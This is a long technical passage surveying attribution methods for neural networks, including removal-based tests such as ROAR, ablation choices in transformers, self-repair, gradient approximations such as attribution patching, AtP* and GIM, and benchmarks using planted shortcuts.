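For the 12 uninformative features, $a_i$ is 0, but the second term is almost never 0. The model uses these features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so replacing them with their average leaves noise in its output. A retrained model can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. The fast drop therefore correctly indicated that this particular model depended on the other 12, while ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model could do without them.

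*GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction about images. It says that ROAR indicates how well a method identifies the key features of a dataset more than it measures a particular model.

An attribution method can even improve its ROAR result by discarding information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* with two coin flips and a label that always equals the first flip. Suppose a method reports the first flip as important half the time and the second flip the other half, depending on the model. Deleting the reported flip removes the information about the label in only half of the cases. If the method instead reports the first flip every time, regardless of the model, deletion always removes that information. The method then gets the best possible ROAR result, although its reports contain no information about the model.

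They tested this on real images by blurring the saliency maps before using them to choose pixels. Let $A$ be the original map, $\tilde A$ the blurred map, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the network and attribution method that produced the map. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network:

$$I(Z; \tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information from the previous section. Blurring the maps lowered the retrained accuracy, which ROAR counts as a better result, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring should not help if ROAR measures how much a map reveals about the network. The comparisons covered three image datasets, nine kinds of map (including random scores and an edge detector) and three fractions of pixels removed. Another way of smoothing the maps improved the result in 74 of 81 comparisons. Some differences were small, and the results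 for GradCAM were inconclusive.

This is probably because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information. Removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out whole patches, while using a noisy map takes out scattered pixels and leaves their neighbours in place. Song and colleagues measured this effect on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, by removing either random pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

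| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither choice depends on the network, yet the rectangle scores far better on ROAR. An earlier comparison on small photographs fits this explanation. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy after retraining until 70% of the pixels were gone. Methods with smooth maps did much better, and smoothing the maps from the paper's own method made it perform as well as the best of them.

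The poor results that Hooker and colleagues found for gradients and integrated gradients are therefore weak evidence that these methods misdescribe a network. Scattered scores would produce a poor result even if the network relied on scattered pixels.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Researchers who ablate components inside a transformer must also choose a replacement, which can be zeros, the component's average output, or its output on another text. Each choice removes something different, as three small cases show. In all three, the component currently outputs $w = 1$. The last column is an average over many replacement texts.

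| Outputs across texts | Model output | Effect of zero ablation | Effect of mean ablation | Effect of resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | $w$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | $w$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or −1, equally often | $\lvert w\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the component adds the same amount whatever the text is. Zero ablation includes this constant contribution in its result, while mean and resample ablation exclude it because the replacement equals the original. Excluding it is reasonable if a researcher wants to know how the model distinguishes one text from another, but not if they plan to delete the component, since deleting it would lower the output by 1.

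All three methods agree on average in the middle row, but the resample effect depends on the replacement text. It is 0 for the half of the replacement texts that also give $w = 1$, and 2 for the others. If a researcher studying the prompt about Honus Wagner draws a replacement from a prompt about another baseball player, the component may look irrelevant to the answer "baseball".

In the bottom row, the output is 1 on every real text. Zero and mean ablation both set $w$ to 0, a value it never takes, and the output drops. Mean ablation can have this problem because the average of several normal values can be abnormal. Resample ablation avoids it by inserting only outputs that the component has produced.

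Resampling does not fully solve the problem. The component's new output comes from one text and the rest of the residual stream from another, and there may be no single text that would produce both. Rushing and Nanda point out that any ablation can put a model into a state that no input could produce. Such a state never occurs in training, so there is no reason to expect the model to respond sensibly to it.

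### Repair through normalisation

The final normalisation in a transformer can produce an unexpected response whose exact cause is known. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. The correct token's logit is therefore $\langle r, L\rangle / S$, where $r$ is the stream, $L$ is the direction that raises that logit, and $\langle r, L\rangle$ is their dot product.

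Ablating a head in the last layer changes the stream by $\Delta h$ and the scaling factor to $S'$. The new logit is

$$\frac{\langle r + \Delta h, L\rangle}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\left(\text{logit} + \Delta\text{DE}\right)$$

where $\Delta\text{DE} = \langle \Delta h, L\rangle / S$ is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the original factor. Subtracting the old logit gives the formula of Rushing and Nanda:

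$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

An attention head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it reduces the stream's norm. The normalization step then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains.

For example, suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 1 of this, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by $0.02 \times 10 - 1.02 \times 1 = -0.82$, so ablation measures the contribution as 0.82 instead of 1. If the head contributed only 0.1, removing it would raise the logit by about 0.1.

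Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. It was above 1, so that normalisation amplified the remaining logits, on this share of those tokens:

| Ablation | Tokens where the remaining logits were scaled up |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Resample | 90.66% |

These percentages measure how often the scaling occurred, not how strong it was. Zero ablation can change the length of the stream much more than the other methods, though for one head in GPT-2 small all three had similar effects.

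Repair by the final normalisation can be observed on its own in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The attention heads and the MLP in each layer run in parallel, so neither receives the other's output, and only the final normalisation can change in response to ablating a last-layer head. Zero-ablating one of these heads sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been adding to it.

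Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They call this figure directional because the raw percentages varied wildly, and they capped each token's value between 0% and 100% before averaging. The average would be 30% if every token had a value of 30%, but also if three tokens in ten reached the upper cap and the rest were at zero. Elsewhere they describe the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If self-repair restores half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

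### Compensation or artefact

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose. After finding the effect of normalisation, they suggested that many cases of self-repair might be uninteresting results of pushing a model into a state it was never trained for. Normalisation multiplies every logit, measured relative to the average logit, by the same factor. This also amplifies the wrong answers and cannot change the order of the answers, so it does not replace what the head did.

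Suppose a rival token in the example above has a logit of 8, and the head does not affect it. Before the ablation, the correct token leads by $10 - 8 = 2$. Removing the head reduces this lead to 1, and the scaling then increases it to 1.02. Normalisation has restored 18% of the lost logit but only 2% of the lost lead. A researcher who measures the difference between two close candidates, as Wang and colleagues did with names, will therefore see much less of this recovery than one who measures a single logit.

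The effect is real for someone who intends to delete the head, because the model will apply the same normalisation after the deletion. But it is misleading as an estimate of what the head contributed in the intact model. For that purpose, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor at its original value. Holding it fixed has a drawback, since the model then divides a residual stream with a smaller norm by a factor computed from the original stream.

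Normalisation does not account for all self-repair. Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to the loss of the name movers but not to similar damage elsewhere, which normalisation cannot explain. This specific response is better evidence of compensation than a rise in a single logit, because almost any removal that reduces the norm of the residual stream can raise a logit.

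### Training the model to handle removals

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026), from the company Guide Labs, proposes calling an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated tolerance. The second, validity, requires the model to have learned during training to handle the altered states, including those produced by removals. The paper cites Hooker and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Jain and colleagues, among others, for the objection that common replacement values fail the second condition.

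Most language models are trained to predict the next token from the text before it, so they never learn what a missing token means. Madsen and colleagues instead trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to recover tokens that had been replaced with a mask token. The share of tokens replaced varied randomly from almost none to almost all. The mask token therefore comes to stand for an unknown token, and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for integrated gradients when they attribute an output to the input.

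This approach avoids a weakness of ROAR, in which Hooker and colleagues trained new networks to test scores from an old one. Steerling-8B is both the model that learned to handle masks and the model people want explained. Madsen and colleagues also credit work from 2024 with training models to accept masks during fine-tuning. Researchers could do this to an existing model, but the scores would then describe the fine-tuned version.

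The evidence that this training improves input scores is thin. Madsen and colleagues' four measures of interpretability all concern a separate part of the model that represents human-readable concepts. None tests whether the input scores predict what happens when someone masks a token. They also report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This suggests that the training does not ruin the model, but it doesn't show whether the attributions are more accurate.

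The paper's use of integrated gradients also weakens the case. The paper defines a token's importance as the change in the output when the mask token replaces it. Integrated gradients instead follows a path of blends between the mask token and the real one, and training included masks and real tokens but no blends. The standard version of the method also changes all the tokens together. For the capped sum, it gives each token 1/2, although masking either one alone changes nothing, so the scores would fail the agreement condition. Masking one token at a time would match both the definition and the training, but it would require an extra run for each token.

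A network can still respond to a meaningless value after being trained on it. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier on pictures whose upper left corner always contained random noise. The corner held no information about the class, and the noise hardly affected the classifier's final accuracy. But the classifier's gradient in that corner was not zero, so small changes to the noise still affected the output.

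Some replacements are also more valid than others. When ContextCite deletes whole sentences from a document, the remaining text is usually ordinary, so a language model can handle it without special training. Zeroing out an attention head produces a much more unusual state. The proposal is therefore most useful for single words, image patches and internal components, which have no natural replacement.

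Even with a valid replacement value, masking one of two statements of the same fact doesn't change the model's output, because the other statement still supplies the fact. Occlusion therefore gives the masked statement a score of zero. Training a model to fill in gaps may make these zero scores more common, because the model learns to recover missing words from the surrounding text.

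## Can gradients stand in for removal?

Gradients can help a researcher choose which parts of a model to test by removal, but they are not reliable enough to replace the test. They are appealing because they take less compute. Removal takes one run of the model per part. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, treating each neuron at each position as a separate part. One backward pass gives the gradients for all of them.

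A low gradient score for a part can be misleading for two reasons. The gradient may misestimate the effect of removing the part, which a better approximation can help with. Or the estimate may be correct, but the effect is small because other parts compensate for the removal, in which case a better approximation won't help.

### Flat stretches and sharp bends

The gradient describes a function at a single point, so it misses the effect of $x$ in the earlier example, $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which is flat at $x = 2$. Researchers call this saturation. A sharp bend can instead make the score too large. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is only 0.1, but gradient times input gives $x$ a score of 10.1. Just below $x = 10$, the score is 0.

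DeepLIFT avoids both errors by replacing the slope at each unit with an average slope. It runs the network on a reference input and on the actual input, and divides the change in each unit's output by the change in its input. In the capped sum $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$, the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the reference $a = b = 0$ to −1 at $a = b = 1$, and its output falls from 1 to 0. The slope at the actual input is 0, but the average slope is $-1/-2 = 1/2$. DeepLIFT multiplies such slopes backwards through the network, as backpropagation does with gradients, and gives each input a score of 1/2. For $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ at $x = 10.1$, it gives $x$ a score of 0.1.

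Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, because average slopes don't combine across layers as gradients do. For example, these two networks agree for all non-negative inputs:

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1 - x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - x_2\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, with a reference of 0, both output 1.

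| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| Removing one input at a time | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

Integrated gradients depends only on the function, so it gives the same scores for two networks that compute the same function. But neither method reproduces the effects of removal in this case, because both divide the total change from the baseline among the inputs instead of measuring the change from removing one input.

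Methods that compare an input with a baseline can also miss inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the basic DeepLIFT rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore add a DeepLIFT rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, which brings the scores closer to Shapley values. Integrated gradients also misses both inputs of $a + b - 2ab$, as shown earlier.

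It is less clear how often saturation spoils saliency maps of images. Kim and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers had built several attribution methods on the idea that saturation or jumps in the gradient make maps noisy, but had not rigorously tested that idea. Researchers have since compared gradients directly with measured effects for components inside transformers.

### Attribution patching

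Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of activation patching. If $a(x)$ is the component's output on the original prompt $x$ and $a(x')$ its output on the second prompt, then

$$f(x) - f\big(x \mid do(A = a(x'))\big) \approx \big(a(x) - a(x')\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial a}$$

The right side multiplies each entry of the difference by its gradient and adds up the results. This is gradient times input with the second prompt as the baseline. The estimate takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components there are.

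*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the formula to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later one. The researchers ranked the edges in small transformers by score and compared the top ones with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand. On two of three tasks, the ranking recovered the circuit better than ACDC, an algorithm that actually patches edges and discards those that make little difference.

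The estimates themselves were poor on the one task where Syed and colleagues compared them with the effects of actually patching each edge. They explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were about twice as large on average. For the edges with the largest errors, the output changed quickly at first as the activation moved towards its replacement, then levelled off, so a gradient taken at the start overestimated the full change. The ranking could still recover a circuit because this only requires separating important edges from unimportant ones. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard.

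The choice of output can make the gradient useless for every component. Researchers often measure the effect of patching with the KL divergence, which is how far the model's probabilities have moved from their original values. The KL divergence is 0 in the intact model and can't be negative, so it is at its minimum there and every gradient is 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this by measuring the difference between two logits instead.

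### AtP\*: saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for the components that attribution patching misses. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and pairs of prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". They then actually patched the components and compared the resulting ranking with the one from attribution patching. Many of the worst misses came from saturated attention.

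An attention head compares a vector from the current position, called a query, with a vector from each available position, called a key. Each comparison gives an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head then averages the positions' value vectors using those weights. When one score is much higher than the rest, its weight is almost 1, and small changes in the scores hardly affect it.

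Suppose an attention head has scores of 10 and 0 for two tokens whose values are 1 and 0. Its output is 0.99995. If patching the first token's key lowers its score to −10, the output falls to 0.00005. The slope at the original score is only 0.000045, so multiplying it by the change of 20 gives a linear estimate of a 0.0009 fall, which is about a thousand times too small.

AtP\*, the corrected method of Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key, then multiplies the exact change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, this gives the correct fall of 0.9999. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs of the model, and the correction removed most of the misses among attention components in the Barcelona test.

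The other correction, GradDrop, deals with direct and indirect effects that cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop computes one estimate per layer, each time blocking the gradient that passes through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. It then averages the sizes of the estimates. In a model with 12 layers, blocking the later layer in the example gives 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other ten gives 0.01. Kramár and colleagues divide by one less than the number of layers to make up for the zero, so the score is

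$$\frac{1.00 + 10 \times 0.01 + 0}{11} = 0.10$$

The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of these numbers. GradDrop only needs to raise the score enough to keep the component on the candidate list. It takes an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another.

GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three largest misses among neurons on the Barcelona prompts. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times as large as the total effect, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

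Kramár and colleagues recommend using the gradient as a filter and then patching the top candidates to measure their actual effects. This removes components whose gradient scores are too high, but it doesn't recover those whose scores are too low, because the filter has rejected them and they are never patched. To check for these, they propose patching random sets of the rejected components and comparing the average effect of sets that contain a given component with that of sets that don't. A statistical test on the differences then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component the filter missed.

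The check assumes that the effects of components roughly add up. In the capped sum, removing $a$ matters only when $b$ is also removed, so if each input has probability $p$ of being in the removed set, the difference for $a$ averages $p$. Keeping this method close to single removals requires small sets, and therefore a small $p$, so a redundant component still looks unimportant.

In these tests the plain gradient found the important components with less compute than any gradient-free alternative, and AtP\* usually improved on it. But the tests covered few prompts and evaluated the ranking of the estimates rather than their size. Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work less well for whole layers, where patching makes a larger change and a linear approximation is less accurate. Ordinary patching is more practical for layers because a model has few of them.

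### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* combines attribution patching with integrated gradients, in a method called EAP-IG. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) presents it as a remedy for zero gradients. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the embeddings of the two prompts, the lists of numbers that represent their tokens when they enter the model. In the version that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives for single components, with the signs reversed to match the formula above, the score is

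$$\big(a(x) - a(x')\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial f\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a}$$

The model runs on $m$ blends of the two prompts, and the average of their gradients replaces the single gradient. Some blends probably lie outside the region where the gradient is nearly 0. The KL divergence also becomes usable, because its gradient is generally not 0 on a blended input. The compute required depends on the number of blends, not the number of components.

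The average differs from the effect of patching one component because blending the prompts changes all the components together, as integrated gradients did with the inputs of the capped sum. To estimate a single removal exactly, a researcher would have to change only that component along the path, which would require a separate path for each component. *MIB* (2025), which introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also tests a version that blends the activations of one layer at a time. This version takes more computation and did worse than blending the prompts in most of the tests.

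Blending also requires both prompts to line up token by token, a practical limit that *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out for this whole family of methods. The paper adds that researchers often judge a circuit by the KL divergence, so choosing edges by the same measure optimises the circuit for the test it will face. This can be useful, but it makes a good result weaker evidence that the scores are right in any other sense.

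Other recent methods change the gradient itself. *RelP* (2025) replaces it with coefficients from LRP and claims closer agreement with activation patching for a similar amount of computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes. This can help where a function bends gently, but the capped function's second derivative is also 0 at $x = 2$, so a correction computed at that point would miss the drop.

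### When attention moves to another token

An attention head can hide the importance of two tokens even if a researcher removes them for real. Suppose three tokens have scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is

$$\frac{e^5 + e^5}{e^5 + e^5 + e^0} \approx 0.997$$

If the head can no longer attend to the first token, the softmax gives almost all the weight to the second, and the output is still about 0.993. If it can attend to neither, the output is 0. Removing either token alone therefore changes the output by about 0.003, while removing both eliminates it. Recomputing the softmax, as AtP\* does, would give the same 0.003, because that is the correct effect of removing one token.

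Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair, although in this report's terms it is redundancy between tokens. They prove that it also makes the gradient small. Let $r_j$ be the score of token $j$, $w_j$ its weight after the softmax, and $g_j$ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. Then

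$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial r_j} = w_j \sum_{k \neq j} w_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

Raising one token's score takes weight from the others. If the other heavily weighted tokens have the same $g$, the gain and loss cancel. In the example, the $g$ values are 1, 1 and 0, so only the third token, with a weight of 0.0034, contributes to the sum. The gradient is $0.498 \times 0.0034 \approx 0.0017$.

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes only the backward pass. It halves the attention scores before recomputing the softmax, which spreads the weights more evenly. The weights in the example become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the formula then gives a gradient of 0.019. The table shows what each gradient predicts when scores fall from 5 to 0.

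| Change | Actual fall in output | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with halved scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score lowered to 0 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| Both scores lowered to 0 | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.189 |

The adjusted gradient comes much closer to the joint effect, but it greatly overestimates the effect of changing one token. Edin and colleagues accept this, saying that the right estimate depends on whether the change a researcher has in mind affects one attention score or several, and that GIM assumes all the interacting scores change.

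GIM also treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant, which removes the repair through normalisation described earlier. In addition, it halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If $X = 3$ and the model multiplies $4X = 12$ by $5X = 15$, the product is 180. The gradient is $4 \times 15 + 12 \times 5 = 120$, so the usual estimate for setting $X$ to 0 is $3 \times 120 = 360$, twice the true change of 180. Halving is exact here, but it is too crude when a component influences one factor more than the other.

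### Benchmark results

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, using GPT-2, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 120 million to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were the name task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the top-ranked edges and patches all the other edges. The score is the area under the curve that plots the share of the model's original performance each circuit retains against the circuit's size. A score can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely.

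| Method | Average of 11 tests | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Single gradient | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Patching each edge for real | not run | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

GIM beat both versions of EAP-IG in all 11 tests. On Qwen it also did much better than actually patching each edge, which measures the effects that attribution patching estimates. A plausible reason is that the benchmark patches many edges together, so the effects of single edges are not the best predictor of the result.

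GIM's advantage depends on how the benchmark treats signs. On a second measure, which ranks edges by the absolute value of their scores, GIM was only comparable to EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful components from harmful ones. Their comparison does not include AtP\* or RelP, so it doesn't show which of the newer corrections is best.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the change to the softmax. Edin and colleagues tested GIM's parts separately only for scores on input tokens, using five models and six datasets. They deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the output fell. Leaving out the softmax change usually altered this result by a few hundredths, and improved it in 9 of the 30 comparisons. Leaving out either of the other two changes usually lowered it far more. For example, on yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2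 2B, the result was 0.59 with all three changes, 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed scaling factor, and 0.09 without the halving of gradients.

The researchers found redundant attention in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times on average depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose to get a manageable set of examples. Halving the scores may have helped only slightly because most cases have little influence on the final ranking of tokens, or because halving is too rough a correction.

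GIM handles only some kinds of redundancy. If two heads feed an MLP neuron that has reached a ceiling, as in the transformer version of the capped sum, the gradient through the neuron is still 0, because none of GIM's three changes affects the flat part of the neuron's response.

### Accurate estimates of small effects

Kramár and colleagues judged AtP\* by how well it matches activation patching, and they acknowledge that patching underestimates the importance of components when later layers compensate for their removal. GradDrop partly counters this by blocking the later layer's response. Suppose, however, that a component has a direct effect of 1 that a later layer cancels completely. GradDrop gives the component a positive score, but a researcher who then uses activation patching to remove false positives will find a total effect of 0 and wrongly drop the component from the list.

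Even an accurate estimate of the effect of removing a head is unhelpful if that effect is a poor guide to what researchers are looking for. Gong and colleagues tested ways to identify backup heads in GPT-2 small while the name movers were still intact. Ablating single heads identified the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.603, compared with 0.650 for the plain gradient and 0.581 for EAP-IG. A more accurate estimate of single-head ablation would be of little use here, since actual ablation did no better than the plain gradient.

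Gong and colleagues also computed GradDrop scores twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranked the heads by the change. This ranking scored 0.938, almost the same as the 0.941 from real ablations in both states. For this task, gradients could replace the second round of removals, but researchers still had to remove the name movers first.

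## What further evidence confirms an attribution?

Gong and colleagues could check their rankings because Wang and colleagues had already labelled the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Most models have no such labels, so some researchers train models whose correct attributions they know in advance. Others test whether attribution scores from an ordinary model predict the results of new experiments.

### Shortcuts planted in the training data

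A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. A researcher can plant one, confirm that the network relies on it, and see whether a heatmap highlights it.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network distinguished empty skies from empty bamboo forests with 97% accuracy, so it could classify images by background alone. The researchers compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two masks. The first assigned all attribution to the background, and the second weighted the first by the method's own map of a background with no animal in it. Similarity to the second mask, measured by SSIM, ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the researchers concluded that the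 methods identify the background.

Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the first mask, but VarGrad fell from 0.98 to 0.075 and SmoothGrad-Squared from 0.89 to 0.063. These two methods did best in ROAR. However, the first mask may itself be wrong. The 97% shows only that the background was sufficient. The network may also have used the animals, and a map that correctly highlighted both would then score lower.

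The maps were little help in detecting a different fault, mislabelled training images. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the map for a mislabelled image looked much like the map from a network that had learned the right label, with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99.

Someone inspecting a real network usually doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had put in other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class. For a network to count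 as normal, that share had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

The table shows how closely the maps matched a mask of the tag when dog photographs contained it.

| Method | Network that relied on the tag | Network that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag about as much when the network ignored it as when the network used it. The gap was wider for hand X-rays, where integrated gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46, but even there a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network used it. No method reliably showed that the network relied on the blurred background.

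Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). With no explanation, the median rating of a network with a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept the user names. In the 2020 study, 54 participants saw heatmaps but relied mainly on the networks' predictions when they rated flawed networks.

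Other researchers have planted features with broadly similar results. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained pairs of models so that a feature mattered more in one than in the other, and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. Zhou, Booth, Ribeiro and Shah tested methods on visible and invisible signals, and Zhou told MIT News that the methods often highlighted something other than the feature the model used. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

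A method that misses a planted shortcut, which is a strong and simple signal, is unlikely to find a faint one. Finding a planted shortcut is weaker evidence that the method will find natural ones, which may affect only some images or work alongside the features that a network should use. Sarpong and Commey report that Bastings and colleagues planted words as shortcuts in text and tested whether attribution methods ranked them near the top. The best method depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset.

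### Networks with built-in circuits

With a planted shortcut, researchers know which input matters but not the mechanism by which the model uses it. With Hao's hand-built LSTMs, they know the mechanism too, and two later tools make this possible for transformers. Tracr (2023) compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know which component carries out each step. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of transformers trained to follow a chosen circuit. During training, the researchers swapped a component's output between inputs and penalised the network if the answer did not change as the circuit required. They also penalised it if components outside the circuit affected the answer.

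These networks can show that a method misses relevant components or includes irrelevant ones, but they are poor tests of the problems caused by redundancy. A compiled program normally has one component for each step, and InterpBench's second penalty discourages backups outside the circuit. A method that ablates one component at a time could therefore do well on these networks and still miss the name movers in GPT-2.

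The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025, on which Edin and colleagues tested GIM, by contrast uses language models with whatever redundancy they learned in ordinary training, but nobody knows their correct circuits. A high score shows that the chosen edges are enough to preserve the model's performance, but another circuit might score equally well, and the scores would not show which one the model relied on.

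### Removing the top-ranked parts and keeping only them

A part is necessary if removing it changes the output, and sufficient if the output stays the same when everything else is removed. Each input is sufficient but not necessary in the capped sum, and necessary but not sufficient in the product $ab$. Running both tests therefore distinguishes these functions, even though their Shapley values are the same.

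A part can pass the sufficiency test even if the model did not use it, just as the second assassin could have killed the dictator alone but never fired. A part that the model did use, such as a word or an attention head, can also fail the test, because removing everything else creates unusual conditions for the model and the part may need its context to have any effect.

For text, researchers usually remove the top-ranked words and measure the change, then keep only those words and measure how much of the output survives. A softer version, which Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, uses all the scores instead of a cut-off. Each word $i$ has a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The sufficiency test keeps word $i$ with probability $s_i$, and the necessity test keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$. Zeros replace the embeddings of the other words. If $H$ is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities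 before and after, and $H_0$ is that distance when every word is blank, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out a flaw. The expected number of words kept in the sufficiency test is $\sum_i s_i$. Doubling every score leaves the ranking alone but keeps twice as many words in one test and removes twice as many in the other, so a method can improve on both by giving higher scores. The effect was large when Llama-3.1-8B classified film reviews:

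| Source of the scores | Words kept on average | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random numbers beat every method except Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduce in the same paper.

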